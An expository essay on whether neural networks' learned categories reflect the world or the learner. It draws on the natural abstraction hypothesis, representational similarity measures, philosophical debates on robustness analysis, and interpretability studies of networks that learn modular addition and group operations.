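# Varying artificial learners' sensors, objectives and architectures to separate world structure from learner structure

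## What it means for a category to belong to the world or to the learner

People sort what they encounter into kinds such as trees, dogs and red things. Philosophers have long argued over how much of this sorting reflects the world and how much reflects people. AI researchers have taken up the question because they now build learners. Would a learner with different senses and goals also group things as "tree" or as "red"?

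The category "tree" is easier to separate from the observer than "red" is. Anyone who measures a trunk can predict something about the roots, branches and shade, whatever instrument they use. But physically different mixtures of light can look the same red to a human eye, which has only three types of colour receptor, and an animal with a fourth type could tell some of those mixtures apart.

World structure means the regularities in observations that hold whoever makes the observations. Learner structure means what the learner contributes. Most categories presumably draw on both, so the useful thing to ask is what happens to a category when one part of the learner changes. In an artificial neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which training tunes on examples) a researcher can change five things:

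- the sensors, meaning the kind of signal the network receives (its modality, such as images, text or sound) and how fine that signal is;
- the data, meaning which scenes or sentences reach those sensors;
- the objective, the quantity that training makes the network increase or reduce. This might be the error in matching human labels or, in self-supervised learning, the error in predicting a hidden part of an image from the rest;
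- the architecture, the fixed wiring plan. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, while a transformer lets every patch draw on every other patch;
- the training procedure, which includes the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the length of training.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is a summary of the world that a wide range of learners, not only humans, would arrive at. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that many of our everyday concepts are natural abstractions. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the essay that introduced his project to check the idea, splits it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts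 people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. A gear illustrates the first claim. It consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The claims can fail separately. For example, a world might compress well into summaries that no human has a word for.

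The mathematical version of the idea rests on natural latents. A latent is a variable that a learner infers instead of observing directly, and a natural latent holds all the information that the parts of a system share, and nothing else. It must meet two conditions. The parts must be independent given the latent, so that once it is known, one part provides no further information about another (mediation). The latent must also be recoverable when any one part is missing (redundancy). For example, in a gas that has settled to an even temperature and pressure, either of two well-separated chunks is enough to measure both quantities. Once they are known, the positions of the molecules in one chunk don't help predict the positions in the other.

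Proofs often use a stronger form of redundancy, in which each part alone must determine the latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* adopts this form for simplicity. A single dog can't meet the requirement for the general properties of dogs, because it may, for example, have three legs. The essay therefore uses large random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts, each big enough to give a decent estimate of those properties. The same approach works for trees.

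Not every system has a natural latent. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias have none, because the flips are independent given the bias but one or two flips cannot reveal it. If 1,000 flips are split into two halves of 500, the bias is a natural latent, because either half gives a good estimate of it. So whether a natural latent exists can depend on how one divides the world into parts, although according to the essay, many reasonable divisions should give about the same latent.

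*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, considers two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latents. Both latents satisfy mediation. The paper proves that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers also satisfies the strong form of redundancy.

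$X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Bob's latent, so that latent must capture whatever they share. If Alice can determine her latent from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, then it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might choose. He could choose $X_1$ itself or $X_2$ itself, since either trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, as redundancy requires. Approximate versions also hold, with some small uncertainty remaining about Alice's latent given Bob's.

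This result about when concepts translate holds for learners with different wiring that predict the same observations equally well. It does not cover a colour camera and a black-and-white one, because they deliver different observations. The phrase "is a function of" is also weaker than it sounds, since a Bob who stores $X_1$ whole has the temperature somewhere in his latent but need not group anything by it.

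How much the observer matters is also disputed. In *The Plan*, Wentworth maintains that the gas example depends only on the gas. For a human, an alien or a superintelligence, the same few variables (energy, particle count, volume) hold all the information useful for predicting the gas's motion more than a fairly short time ahead. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* disagrees. If one side of a room was colder before the temperature evened out, a computer of unlimited power could find traces of that history linking the two chunks of gas, even after accounting for temperature and pressure. On this view, the chunks are independent only for an observer that cannot track so much detail. That limit probably applies to every learner anyone will build, so the objection may not matter in practice, but it does mean that the standard example of world structure includes a little learner structure.

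### What each side expects of varied learners

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, argues that when learners converge, it is almost entirely because they are similar to one another. A system with a colour camera may form a category for blue, for example, but one with a black-and-white camera will not. The essay's clearest example changes only the goal. Two programs play on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, and can flip the pixel under their cursor. One program earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other earns them for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square. If both programs must stay short, the first should come to treat the board as two halves and the second as a rim and a middle. This is a thought experiment, though the outcome is hard to doubt.

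I would be a poor test all the same, if one takes the hypothesis on its own terms.

The pixel game is a poor test because its board has no structure to discover. The board starts in a random configuration, and if the pixels are independent, none carries information about any other, so the only natural latent is an empty one. The category "top half" comes from the scoring rule, as a commenter on the essay also argued. A fair test needs a world whose parts carry information about each other.

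A defender of the hypothesis, replying to the same essay, agreed that learners must share most of their environment to converge, but denied that they must share senses, goals or constraints. The more their senses differ, the defender argued, the more capable they must be before they converge. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. If learners with different goals failed to converge, that would be among the clearest refutations of the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward broad competence and the learners attain it. Narrower learners would use only some of the natural abstractions, but still from the same discrete set.

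The two sides therefore differ most over capable learners with different goals in the same rich world. The defender expects these learners to form the same categories, while the critic expects their categories to differ. Weak or narrow learners are a poor test of the two views, because the defender can attribute disagreement to their lack of ability and the critic can attribute agreement to something they have in common. *Abstractions are not Natural* relays a suggestion to measure how far a goal must change before the categories change much, which would make naturalness a matter of degree and make it harder for either side to explain away the results.

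Agreement between learners could also be insufficient evidence for the hypothesis. A commenter under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that there is a unique set of them, and takes competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness. If two networks both have a usable category for trees, that is better evidence that useful abstractions exist than that the set is unique.

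### Why human agreement cannot settle it

*The Concepts* bases an argument on how remarkably well people agree on categories. A one-megabyte picture has 8 million bits, so there are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting such pictures into "dog" and "not dog". No one could pick out an arbitrary rule from a handful of examples, yet people usually grasp what someone means by "dog" after one to five. Nearly all the narrowing down of possible rules must therefore happen before anyone names anything, as people notice patterns that other people notice too.

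That seems right, but it doesn't settle where the shared patterns come from. People have similar eyes, brains and needs. If evolution had given every human the same arbitrary preference for certain groupings, children would learn words just as fast.

Unlike with a child, a researcher can set every part of a network, retrain it from new random weights to measure how much the results vary by chance, and remove a component to see what is lost. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compares recurrent networks, which feed their own internal state back in at each step, on decision-making tasks. Networks with symbolic inputs reproduced human behaviour poorly. Retraining only their input connections on natural inputs, while keeping the recurrent weights fixed, made their behaviour more human-like, and the researchers could not distinguish the resulting internal dynamics from those of networks trained on natural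 inputs throughout. When symbols instead drove recurrent weights from natural training, the dynamics differed from those of symbol-trained networks by more than those networks differed from one another across random seeds. The difference in behaviour therefore seems to come more from the inputs than from the recurrent weights.

Networks also share structure with one another, so their agreement on a category is evidence that it belongs to the world only to the extent that they differ in relevant ways. Some researchers claim that networks converge very broadly, most prominently in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the extent of that convergence as unclear.

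### How to measure agreement

A representation is the list of numbers (vector) that a network uses to encode an input at a given layer. Researchers compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one places close together and which it places far apart. Representational alignment is the degree to which these patterns match between two learners. Comparing the vectors entry by entry would not work, because they may differ in length and the first entry of one has no special relation to the first entry of the other.

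A linear probe tests for one category at a time. The researcher freezes the network, takes its vector $h$ for each picture, and trains only the $w$ and $b$ of a classifier that labels the picture "tree" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$. High accuracy on new pictures means that the category is easy to read from the representation, which is similar to the guarantee in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. The network may still not use the category, and its vectors for trees may not be closer to one another than to its vectors for other things.

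Any such score should be compared with an untrained baseline, which is the score of the same architecture with random weights. A random network still preserves much of its input, so pictures with similar pixels tend to get similar vectors. If a probe detected "tree" with 85% accuracy in a trained network and 80% in an untrained one, learning would account for only five percentage points.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares two layouts item by item. For each item, list its $k$ nearest neighbours under each learner, count how many appear on both lists, divide by $k$, and average over all items. Suppose that two learners encode five items with a single number each (real networks use hundreds or thousands). Learner A gives oak 0, pine 1, shrub 3, tomato 7 and fire engine 12. Learner B, which roughly follows size, gives tomato 0, shrub 2, fire engine 5, oak 9 and pine 10. With $k = 2$:

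| Item | Nearest two for A | Nearest two for B | Share in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak | pine, shrub | pine, fire engine | 1/2 |
| Pine | oak, shrub | oak, fire engine | 1/2 |
| Shrub | pine, oak | tomato, fire engine | 0 |
| Tomato | shrub, fire engine | shrub, fire engine | 1 |
| Fire engine | tomato, shrub | shrub, oak | 1/2 |

The shares add up to 2.5, and dividing by five items gives an overlap of 0.5, which is what we would expect by chance. If B's neighbours were a random choice of $k$ from the other $n-1$ items, each of A's neighbours would be among them with probability $k/(n-1)$, here 2/4. An overlap score therefore means little without $n$ and $k$. With 1,000 items and $k = 10$, the chance level falls to about 0.01, and an overlap of 0.5 would be very strong agreement.

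Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layouts at once. For each learner, fill a table with the similarity of every pair of items, usually the dot product of their vectors, and centre it by subtracting row and column averages and adding back the overall average. Then multiply matching entries of the two centred tables, $K$ and $L$, add up the products, and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1:

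$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

With one number per item, CKA reduces to the squared correlation, which is 0.26 for the five items above. Shuffling B's numbers among the items would give 0.25 on average, so CKA also shows no similarity beyond chance here. However, the two measures can give different results. Two networks that both separate plants sharply from vehicles may have a high CKA even if they differ in which plants they represent as similar.

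### What a change to one part can reveal

The basic experiment changes one thing about the learner or the world, holds the rest fixed and compares the resulting categories. If different learners form the same category in the same world, that is evidence that the category reflects the world's structure, though it could also come from whatever the experimenter held fixed. A category that the same learner forms regardless of the data probably comes from the learner.

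| What changes | What stays fixed | Agreement suggests | Disagreement suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor, such as a colour or a grey camera | Scenes, objective, architecture | The category does not depend on that signal, though the shared objective or wiring may still produce it | One sensor lacks the information, or the learner is too weak to infer it by another route |
| Objective, such as naming objects or predicting hidden patches | Sensor, data, architecture | The category is useful for more than one goal | The goal helps to select the category |
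| Architecture, such as convolutional or transformer | Sensor, data, objective | Neither wiring plan is needed for the category; shared data or a shared objective may be | The wiring favours some groupings over others |
| World, meaning the scenes that supply the data | The whole learner | The learner supplies the category, or both worlds contain the same regularity | The category follows regularities in the data |

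## When agreement among different learners is evidence

When several different learners all form the category "tree", the cause may be trees or something the learners have in common. Population biologists faced a similar problem with their equations in the 1960s and responded with robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result persists across models or methods that rest on different assumptions. Philosophers still disagree about how much such a check can reveal about the world.

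### From a shared result to a robust theorem

Levins (1966) pointed out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists simplify instead, and every simplification is false to some degree. Levins wanted to know whether a model's result came from its biology or from its simplifications, so he proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If they all give similar results, then "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* likens this to old advice for left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers to look for where the papers' lies intersect. That advice works badly if all the papers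 print the same agency's report.

One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and both supported the claim. But in both, Levins reasoned from what would be optimal for the population and ignored genetics. He therefore built a third model around a single gene with two variants, which also supported the claim.

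Philosophers usually discuss a different example, the Volterra principle. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, starts from the simplest model of predators and prey, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently. With $V$ prey and $P$ predators,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ sets how fast predators catch prey, and $b$ sets how many new predators each catch produces. The populations rise and fall in cycles. Setting both equations to zero gives their long-run averages, $\hat{P} = r/a$ for predators and $\hat{V} = m/(ab)$ for prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey on average. For example, if $r = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, with animals counted in thousands, the averages are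 10,000 prey and 10,000 predators. If the pesticide changes $r$ to 0.8 and $m$ to 0.7, they become 14,000 prey and 8,000 predators.

Now suppose the habitat can support at most $K$ prey. The average number of predators becomes $(r/a)(1 - \hat{V}/K)$. With $K = 100$, the same pesticide takes the system from 10 prey and 9 predators to 14 prey and 6.9 predators, so the principle still holds. Weisberg reports that it also holds when each predator can eat only a limited amount. But the endless cycles of the original model disappear with any limit on the number of prey.

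Weisberg describes how theorists get from such results to a general claim. They first find a result that a varied group of models shares, then look for the structure in the models that produces it. In this case, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The theorists then combine the structure and the result into a conditional statement, which Weisberg calls a robust theorem: other things being equal, if a system has this structure, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. They also have to say what the mathematics stands for in nature, and test how far conditions can change before the structure stops producing the result. Someone must still check separately whether a particular lake or field has the structure.

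The corresponding theorem for learners would have the form "if condition X holds, learners form the category 'tree'". X is hard to identify because it could be a regularity in trees or a tendency of the learners.

Levins gives an example in which models agree for the wrong reason. Two quite different models imply that a species with a high growth rate will have a smaller average population. One is a simple growth equation with a population ceiling, and the other has many predators and prey and no ceiling. But in both, a high growth rate also makes an overgrown population crash faster. Nobody intended this when defining the growth rate, and it may not be true of real species. Adding outside predation to the simple equation can reverse the result.

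### The dispute over confirmation without data

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that robustness analysis tries to confirm claims about nature without observing it. As Weisberg reconstructs their argument, a theorist who knows that at least one of the models is true can trust whatever they all imply. But if all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their shared implication may be false. All real models contain idealisations, so the method seems to fail in just the cases where biologists want to use it.

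In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins answered that most models are partly true and partly false. If the models' shared core $C$ implies a result $R$ when combined with every admissible version $V_1, V_2, \ldots$ of the parts that vary, then $C$ implies $R$ by itself. Biologists usually can't try every alternative, but the wider the range they try, the more confident they can be that $R$ depends on $C$. They rely on observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions. Weisberg's reply concedes more to the critics, holding that robustness analysis only identifies robust theorems, and that the reason to believe them is the past success of the same kind of mathematics in representing populations.

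The philosopher William Wimsatt had a broader notion of robustness, which covered instruments and experiments as well as models. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* presents Wimsatt's argument for it in terms of probability. If each of $n$ methods independently misleads with probability $p_0$, all of them mislead at once with probability $p_0^n$. Three such methods that each mislead one time in ten would all mislead at once only one time in a thousand.

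Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, extend this reasoning to models. They focus mainly on assumptions that theorists make only to keep the mathematics solvable. Agreement between models that make different assumptions of this kind should raise our confidence in the result if we have no reason to expect one assumption to cause the same error as another. An earlier version, *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007), adds that a false assumption is no ground for criticising a result that does not depend on it.

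Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that models lack the independence that would make their agreement evidence. She contrasts them with weighing scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to have the same fault. The person's weight explains the agreement because it causes every reading. But no causal process leads from the fish in a lake to the solution of a model's equation, so the truth of a result does not explain models' agreement in this way.

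Harris also points out that the models share a core. Suppose someone knows that pesticides help prey in nature but has no idea why. If they learn that one model gives this result, they should expect it from another model with the same core, so the two results are not independent. The argument is stronger if one assumes that the core causes the result in nature, because both models were then already likely to give it. Even so, most models share some of their simplifications, so their results are still not fully independent.

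Aki Lehtinen, one of the three authors whom Harris criticises, responds in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026). He accepts her point about the shared core but argues that it helps defenders of robustness like himself, because if one derivation should make us expect another from the same core, it should also make us more confident that the core matters. He proposes two rules. Deriving a result from a new set of assumptions raises the probability that each assumption in the set is needed, and deriving it without a given assumption lowers the probability that that assumption is needed. For example, the original model gives the prey nowhere to hide. Someone who suspected that the Volterra principle depended on this should suspect it less when a model with hiding places gives the same result.

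McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) object that accounts of this kind treat logical truths as if they were evidence. Lehtinen answers that only a reasoner who already knew every consequence of every assumption would have nothing to learn. That seems right, but what we learn is which assumptions a result needs, and Lehtinen grants that this is not direct evidence about nature. His earlier paper, *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, describes how it can become indirect evidence, because a model often has many other results, and data that support those may also support the robust one.

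### How a shared bias changes the odds

Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the category "tree" belongs to the world. Each learner will form the category with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Three learners all form it. To update, the researcher multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that all three would form the category if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would if it is false.

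| Relation between the three learners | Chance of agreement if the category is in the world | Chance of agreement if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.3³ = 0.027 | 27 | 0.96 |
| All copy one bias | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| The shared bias itself predicts agreement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |

Learners that share a bias either all form the category or all miss it, so three of them provide only as much evidence as one. If the bias would make them agree whether or not the category exists in the world, their agreement provides no evidence that it does, however many learners there are.

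In practice the researcher rarely knows which row applies, and even a modest suspicion of a shared bias makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose the learners look independent, but there is a 20% chance of an unnoticed bias that would make all three agree with probability 0.9 when the category is not in the world. The chance of agreement without world structure is then $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.027 \approx 0.20$. The likelihood ratio falls from 27 to about 3.6, and the final probability from 0.96 to 0.78.

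### Ruling out rival explanations

One learner that lacks a suspected bias is therefore more useful than many additional learners that have it. This fits Schupbach's account, in which a new method helps when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of small particles in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown first saw it in pollen from one wildflower and suspected that the grains' unusual shape caused it. But other pollens, other organic matter and eventually inorganic particles moved too. Later experimenters changed the fluid, the container and the surroundings, and the motion persisted.

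Schupbach notes that these experiments were far from independent. Two of them might use the same fluid and suspend the particles in the same way, so a hidden fault in one would probably affect the other. They were useful because each ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had left open. Using inorganic particles, for instance, eliminated the idea that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. The motion did change with the size of the particles and the temperature of the fluid, which was also informative. Jean Perrin took the whole pattern as support for Einstein's explanation that invisible molecules were pushing the particles.

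The same approach works in the Bayesian example. The three learners' shared bias predicted their agreement, so the probability that the category is in the world stayed at 0.5. Suppose a fourth learner without the bias forms the category with probability 0.9 if the category is in the world and 0.3 if not. If this learner forms the category, the probability that it is in the world rises to 0.75, which is higher than any number of biased learners could raise it.

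Lehtinen criticises the later, 2018 version of Schupbach's account for assuming that if the favoured hypothesis is true, the next model is almost certain to give the same result. Modellers could be that sure only if they already expected the change in the model to be irrelevant, and then they would learn almost nothing from the result. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) also describes limits to the account when the methods are models. But the basic idea works without near-certainty. If a fourth learner has a 0.6 chance of forming the category when it is in the world, and a 0.3 chance when it isn't, then seeing the learner form it still doubles the odds that the category is in the world.

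### Whether a trained network is a model or an instrument

A model in Levins's sense is written by a theorist, and its results follow from the theorist's assumptions. The Volterra equations, for example, would have the same solutions even if every fish died. Trees, by contrast, affect a network trained on photographs of them. Light from the trees reaches a camera, the pixel values alter the network's weights, and the weights determine how the network groups new pictures. If the trees had been different, the groupings might have been too. Harris finds this kind of causal link in scales but not in models.

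Orzack and Sober's objection is therefore much weaker here. A researcher who trains three networks on photographs and finds the same category in each has made three observations, and their outcome depends on the data as well as the code. Lehtinen similarly distinguishes experiments from models because an experimental result is itself empirical evidence. He adds that we can learn something by repeating an experiment but not by repeating a derivation. Retraining a network from new random weights is more like repeating an experiment, since it can reveal that a category appeared by luck.

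But instruments can agree and still be wrong. Lehtinen cites Stegenga and Menon (2017), among others, for criticism of robustness in experiments. Harris quotes the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who warn that unreliable instruments will also agree if they accurately measure some feature other than the intended one. Networks are especially prone to this problem because their only information about the world comes from a dataset. For example, three networks trained on photographs from the internet might agree because they all accurately measure how people photograph trees, rather than the trees themselves.

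A manufacturer can also test a scale on known weights, but nobody has a list of the true natural abstractions to test a network against. The closest substitute is an artificial task whose structure the experimenter designed, such as the pixel game in *Abstractions are not Natural*. But a person wrote the "world" of such a task, and Orzack and Sober's objection applies again. Agreement between networks on the task can show that they recover structure when it is present, but not that forests or animals have structure of that kind.

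### What artificial learners have in common

Experimenters, unlike modellers, do not necessarily know every component that affects their results, as Lehtinen points out. Networks are like experiments in this way too. They tend to share at least four things that could make them agree without any matching structure in the world:

- Data that people chose or wrote. People tend to photograph things that they have names for, often one at a time and near the middle of the frame, and they write text in human categories to begin with. Two networks trained on entirely separate collections still share these habits. Recordings from a camera that nobody aims would avoid some of them.
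- Related architectures. Many networks for images and many networks for text are transformers. If this wiring favours certain groupings, they will appear in both. An untrained baseline can detect part of the effect, though it cannot show what the wiring makes easy to learn.
- The same gradient training. Almost all of these networks learn by repeatedly adjusting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If this procedure finds simple groupings first, networks may agree on a simple grouping even when a complicated one would predict equally well. Comparison with an animal is useful here, because there is no guarantee that brains learn by the same procedure.
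- Selection on human-made benchmarks. Developers keep designs that do well on standard tests, such as naming the objects in photographs, and researchers mostly compare the designs that developers kept. A design that sorted the world differently may have disappeared long before anyone could compare it with the others.

Selecting learners by their benchmark scores is a particular problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because its defenders want to compare only capable learners. If capability is judged by how well a learner names things as people do, the comparison excludes learners that would disagree with people. A fairer measure would be how well the learner predicts raw observations, such as the next frame of a video.

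Some of these biases may also be universal. For example, any learner with limited memory might prefer simple groupings. Agreement resulting from this preference would extend to a wide range of learners, as the definition of a natural abstraction requires, even though it would come partly from the learners.

### Why disagreement is easier to interpret

Shared causes are a much smaller problem when learners disagree. Suppose two sets of networks differ only in whether their pictures are in colour or grey, and over many random starts the colour networks separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones while the grey networks do not. Colour must be responsible, because the data, wiring and training procedure are otherwise the same. If both sets had separated the tomatoes, the explanation could have been the texture of the fruit, the way people photograph ripe tomatoes, a bias in the wiring or several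 of these together.

This reasoning requires that only one thing changed. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer may also require changing the number of weights or the length of training, and any of these changes could cause the disagreement. The disagreement must also be larger than the chance variation between copies of the same learner trained from different random starts.

Even when the cause of a disagreement is clear, its implications for the category depend on how capable the learner is. In the Bayesian example, suppose that the fourth learner, which lacks the bias, fails to form the category. Failure has probability 0.1 if the category is in the world and 0.7 if it is not, so the probability that the category is in the world drops from 0.5 to 0.125, a bigger change than agreement would have produced. But if the learner had only a 0.4 chance of finding a category that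 was in the world, its failure would lower the probability only to 0.46.

### Agreement on a category that has good rivals

Even if a researcher rules out every shared bias, "tree" may not be the only category that would have served the learners well. Levins discussed a similar situation in ecology. He used the term "sufficient parameters" for summaries, such as fitness or the breadth of a niche, that are far fewer than the details beneath them but contain most of the important information about a system at a given level. This is close to the idea of a natural abstraction. Yet Levins gave two formulas for niche breadth $B$, where $p_i$ is the share of a species found in habitat $i$:

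$$\log B = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{B} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Both formulas meet Levins's requirements. For example, a species spread evenly over $N$ habitats has a breadth of $N$ under either. He applied them to ten kinds of Puerto Rican fruit fly, using 21 collections from 1962 in place of habitats. The formulas agree on which species has the broadest niche and which has the narrowest, but they rank some of the others differently. *Drosophila melanogaster* scores 14.4 on the first formula, ahead of a species labelled X6 at 13.9. On the second it scores 10.5, behind X6 at 12.0. Levins did not regard either measure as the true one and recommended reporting both.

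Networks that agree on "tree" might have predicted just as well with "woody plant" or "plant taller than a person", which would classify some shrubs and saplings differently. A researcher could test this by making some networks use one of these other categories and measuring whether they predict new observations less accurately.

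## Small tasks whose structure is known exactly

In simple arithmetic tasks, one short rule describes the whole "world", so researchers can compare networks with a known truth. The most popular task is addition modulo $p$, which works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives two numbers from 0 to $p-1$ as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3, and must output the remainder of their sum after division by $p$. Researchers can then examine how similar networks that all add correctly are inside.

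### Numbers on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113 and found that it placed the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $2\pi kn/p$, so the network can add numbers by adding angles. It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

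| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score with $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with $k = 2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both added | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With $k = 1$, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than 0 and 2. With $k = 2$, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the next-highest scores belong to 4 and 5. Adding the scores from both frequencies increases the margin to 1.60, and trained networks usually combine several frequencies.

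A network that uses only $k = 1$ and one that uses only $k = 2$ give the same answers by the same method. But the two nearest neighbours of $n$ are $n \pm 1$ in the first and $n \pm 3$ in the second, so the networks' mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is 0, below the chance level of 1/3. Their CKA is also exactly 0. Yet multiplying every number by 2 turns one circle into the other and preserves the rule, because $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$. When $p$ is prime, nothing in the rule of addition favours one frequency over another, so the choice must come from the learner, for example from its random starting weights.

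### The same family of solutions with different members

Addition modulo $p$ is a group, a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups to predict the result of combining two elements, $a$ and $b$. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element $a$ so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices, and each group has a limited number of basic schemes for doing this. The networks appeared to use these schemes to encode $a$ and $b$ as matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. This sum is largest when $c$ is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is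 $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, so the circles are a special case.

In one network trained on shuffles of five objects, two schemes explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and deleting the rest did not hurt the network's performance. Deleting the matrix product for the more important scheme raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

Across 50 random starts, however, networks with the same architecture and task learned different schemes. Most used both a scheme that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even and one that uses 4-by-4 matrices. Some used others, and none used the largest. The number of schemes also varied, and transformers consistently learned fewer than plain networks without attention, despite having more parameters. Simplicity did not fully explain which schemes the networks learned. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that universality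 holds in a weak form, in which all the networks use solutions from one family, but which ones a given network uses is somewhat arbitrary.

Unlike the frequencies for a prime $p$, these schemes differ in what they can express. For example, the odd-or-even scheme cannot distinguish most shuffles from each other. So the learner has an influence even when the options are not interchangeable.

A network can also perform a group's operation without clearly encoding every concept mathematicians would use to describe the group. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested for concepts such as the identity element, commutativity and subgroups. They concluded that researchers can extract such structure from even small networks "in some cases".

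### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place the numbers on identical circles may still compute with them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. One, the "clock", is the algorithm Nanda's group described. It adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.

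The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which falls inside the circle. For $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies at an angle of 206°, and the midpoint of 0 and 1, which have the same sum modulo 7, lies in the opposite direction, at 26°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify that line, much like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values but no multiplication.

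The pizza has a weakness, because its scores contain an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The extra factor is 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. This difference lets researchers identify the algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are often closer on another.

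Which algorithm a network learns depends on its attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that controls it. At 0, every position draws equally on every other, and at 1, the network uses the attention weights it learns. Networks with a low setting mostly learned the pizza and those with a high setting mostly learned the clock, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a higher setting to switch to the clock. The researchers suggest that stronger attention favors the clock because attention makes multiplication easy, while the ordinary layers are better suited to absolute values.

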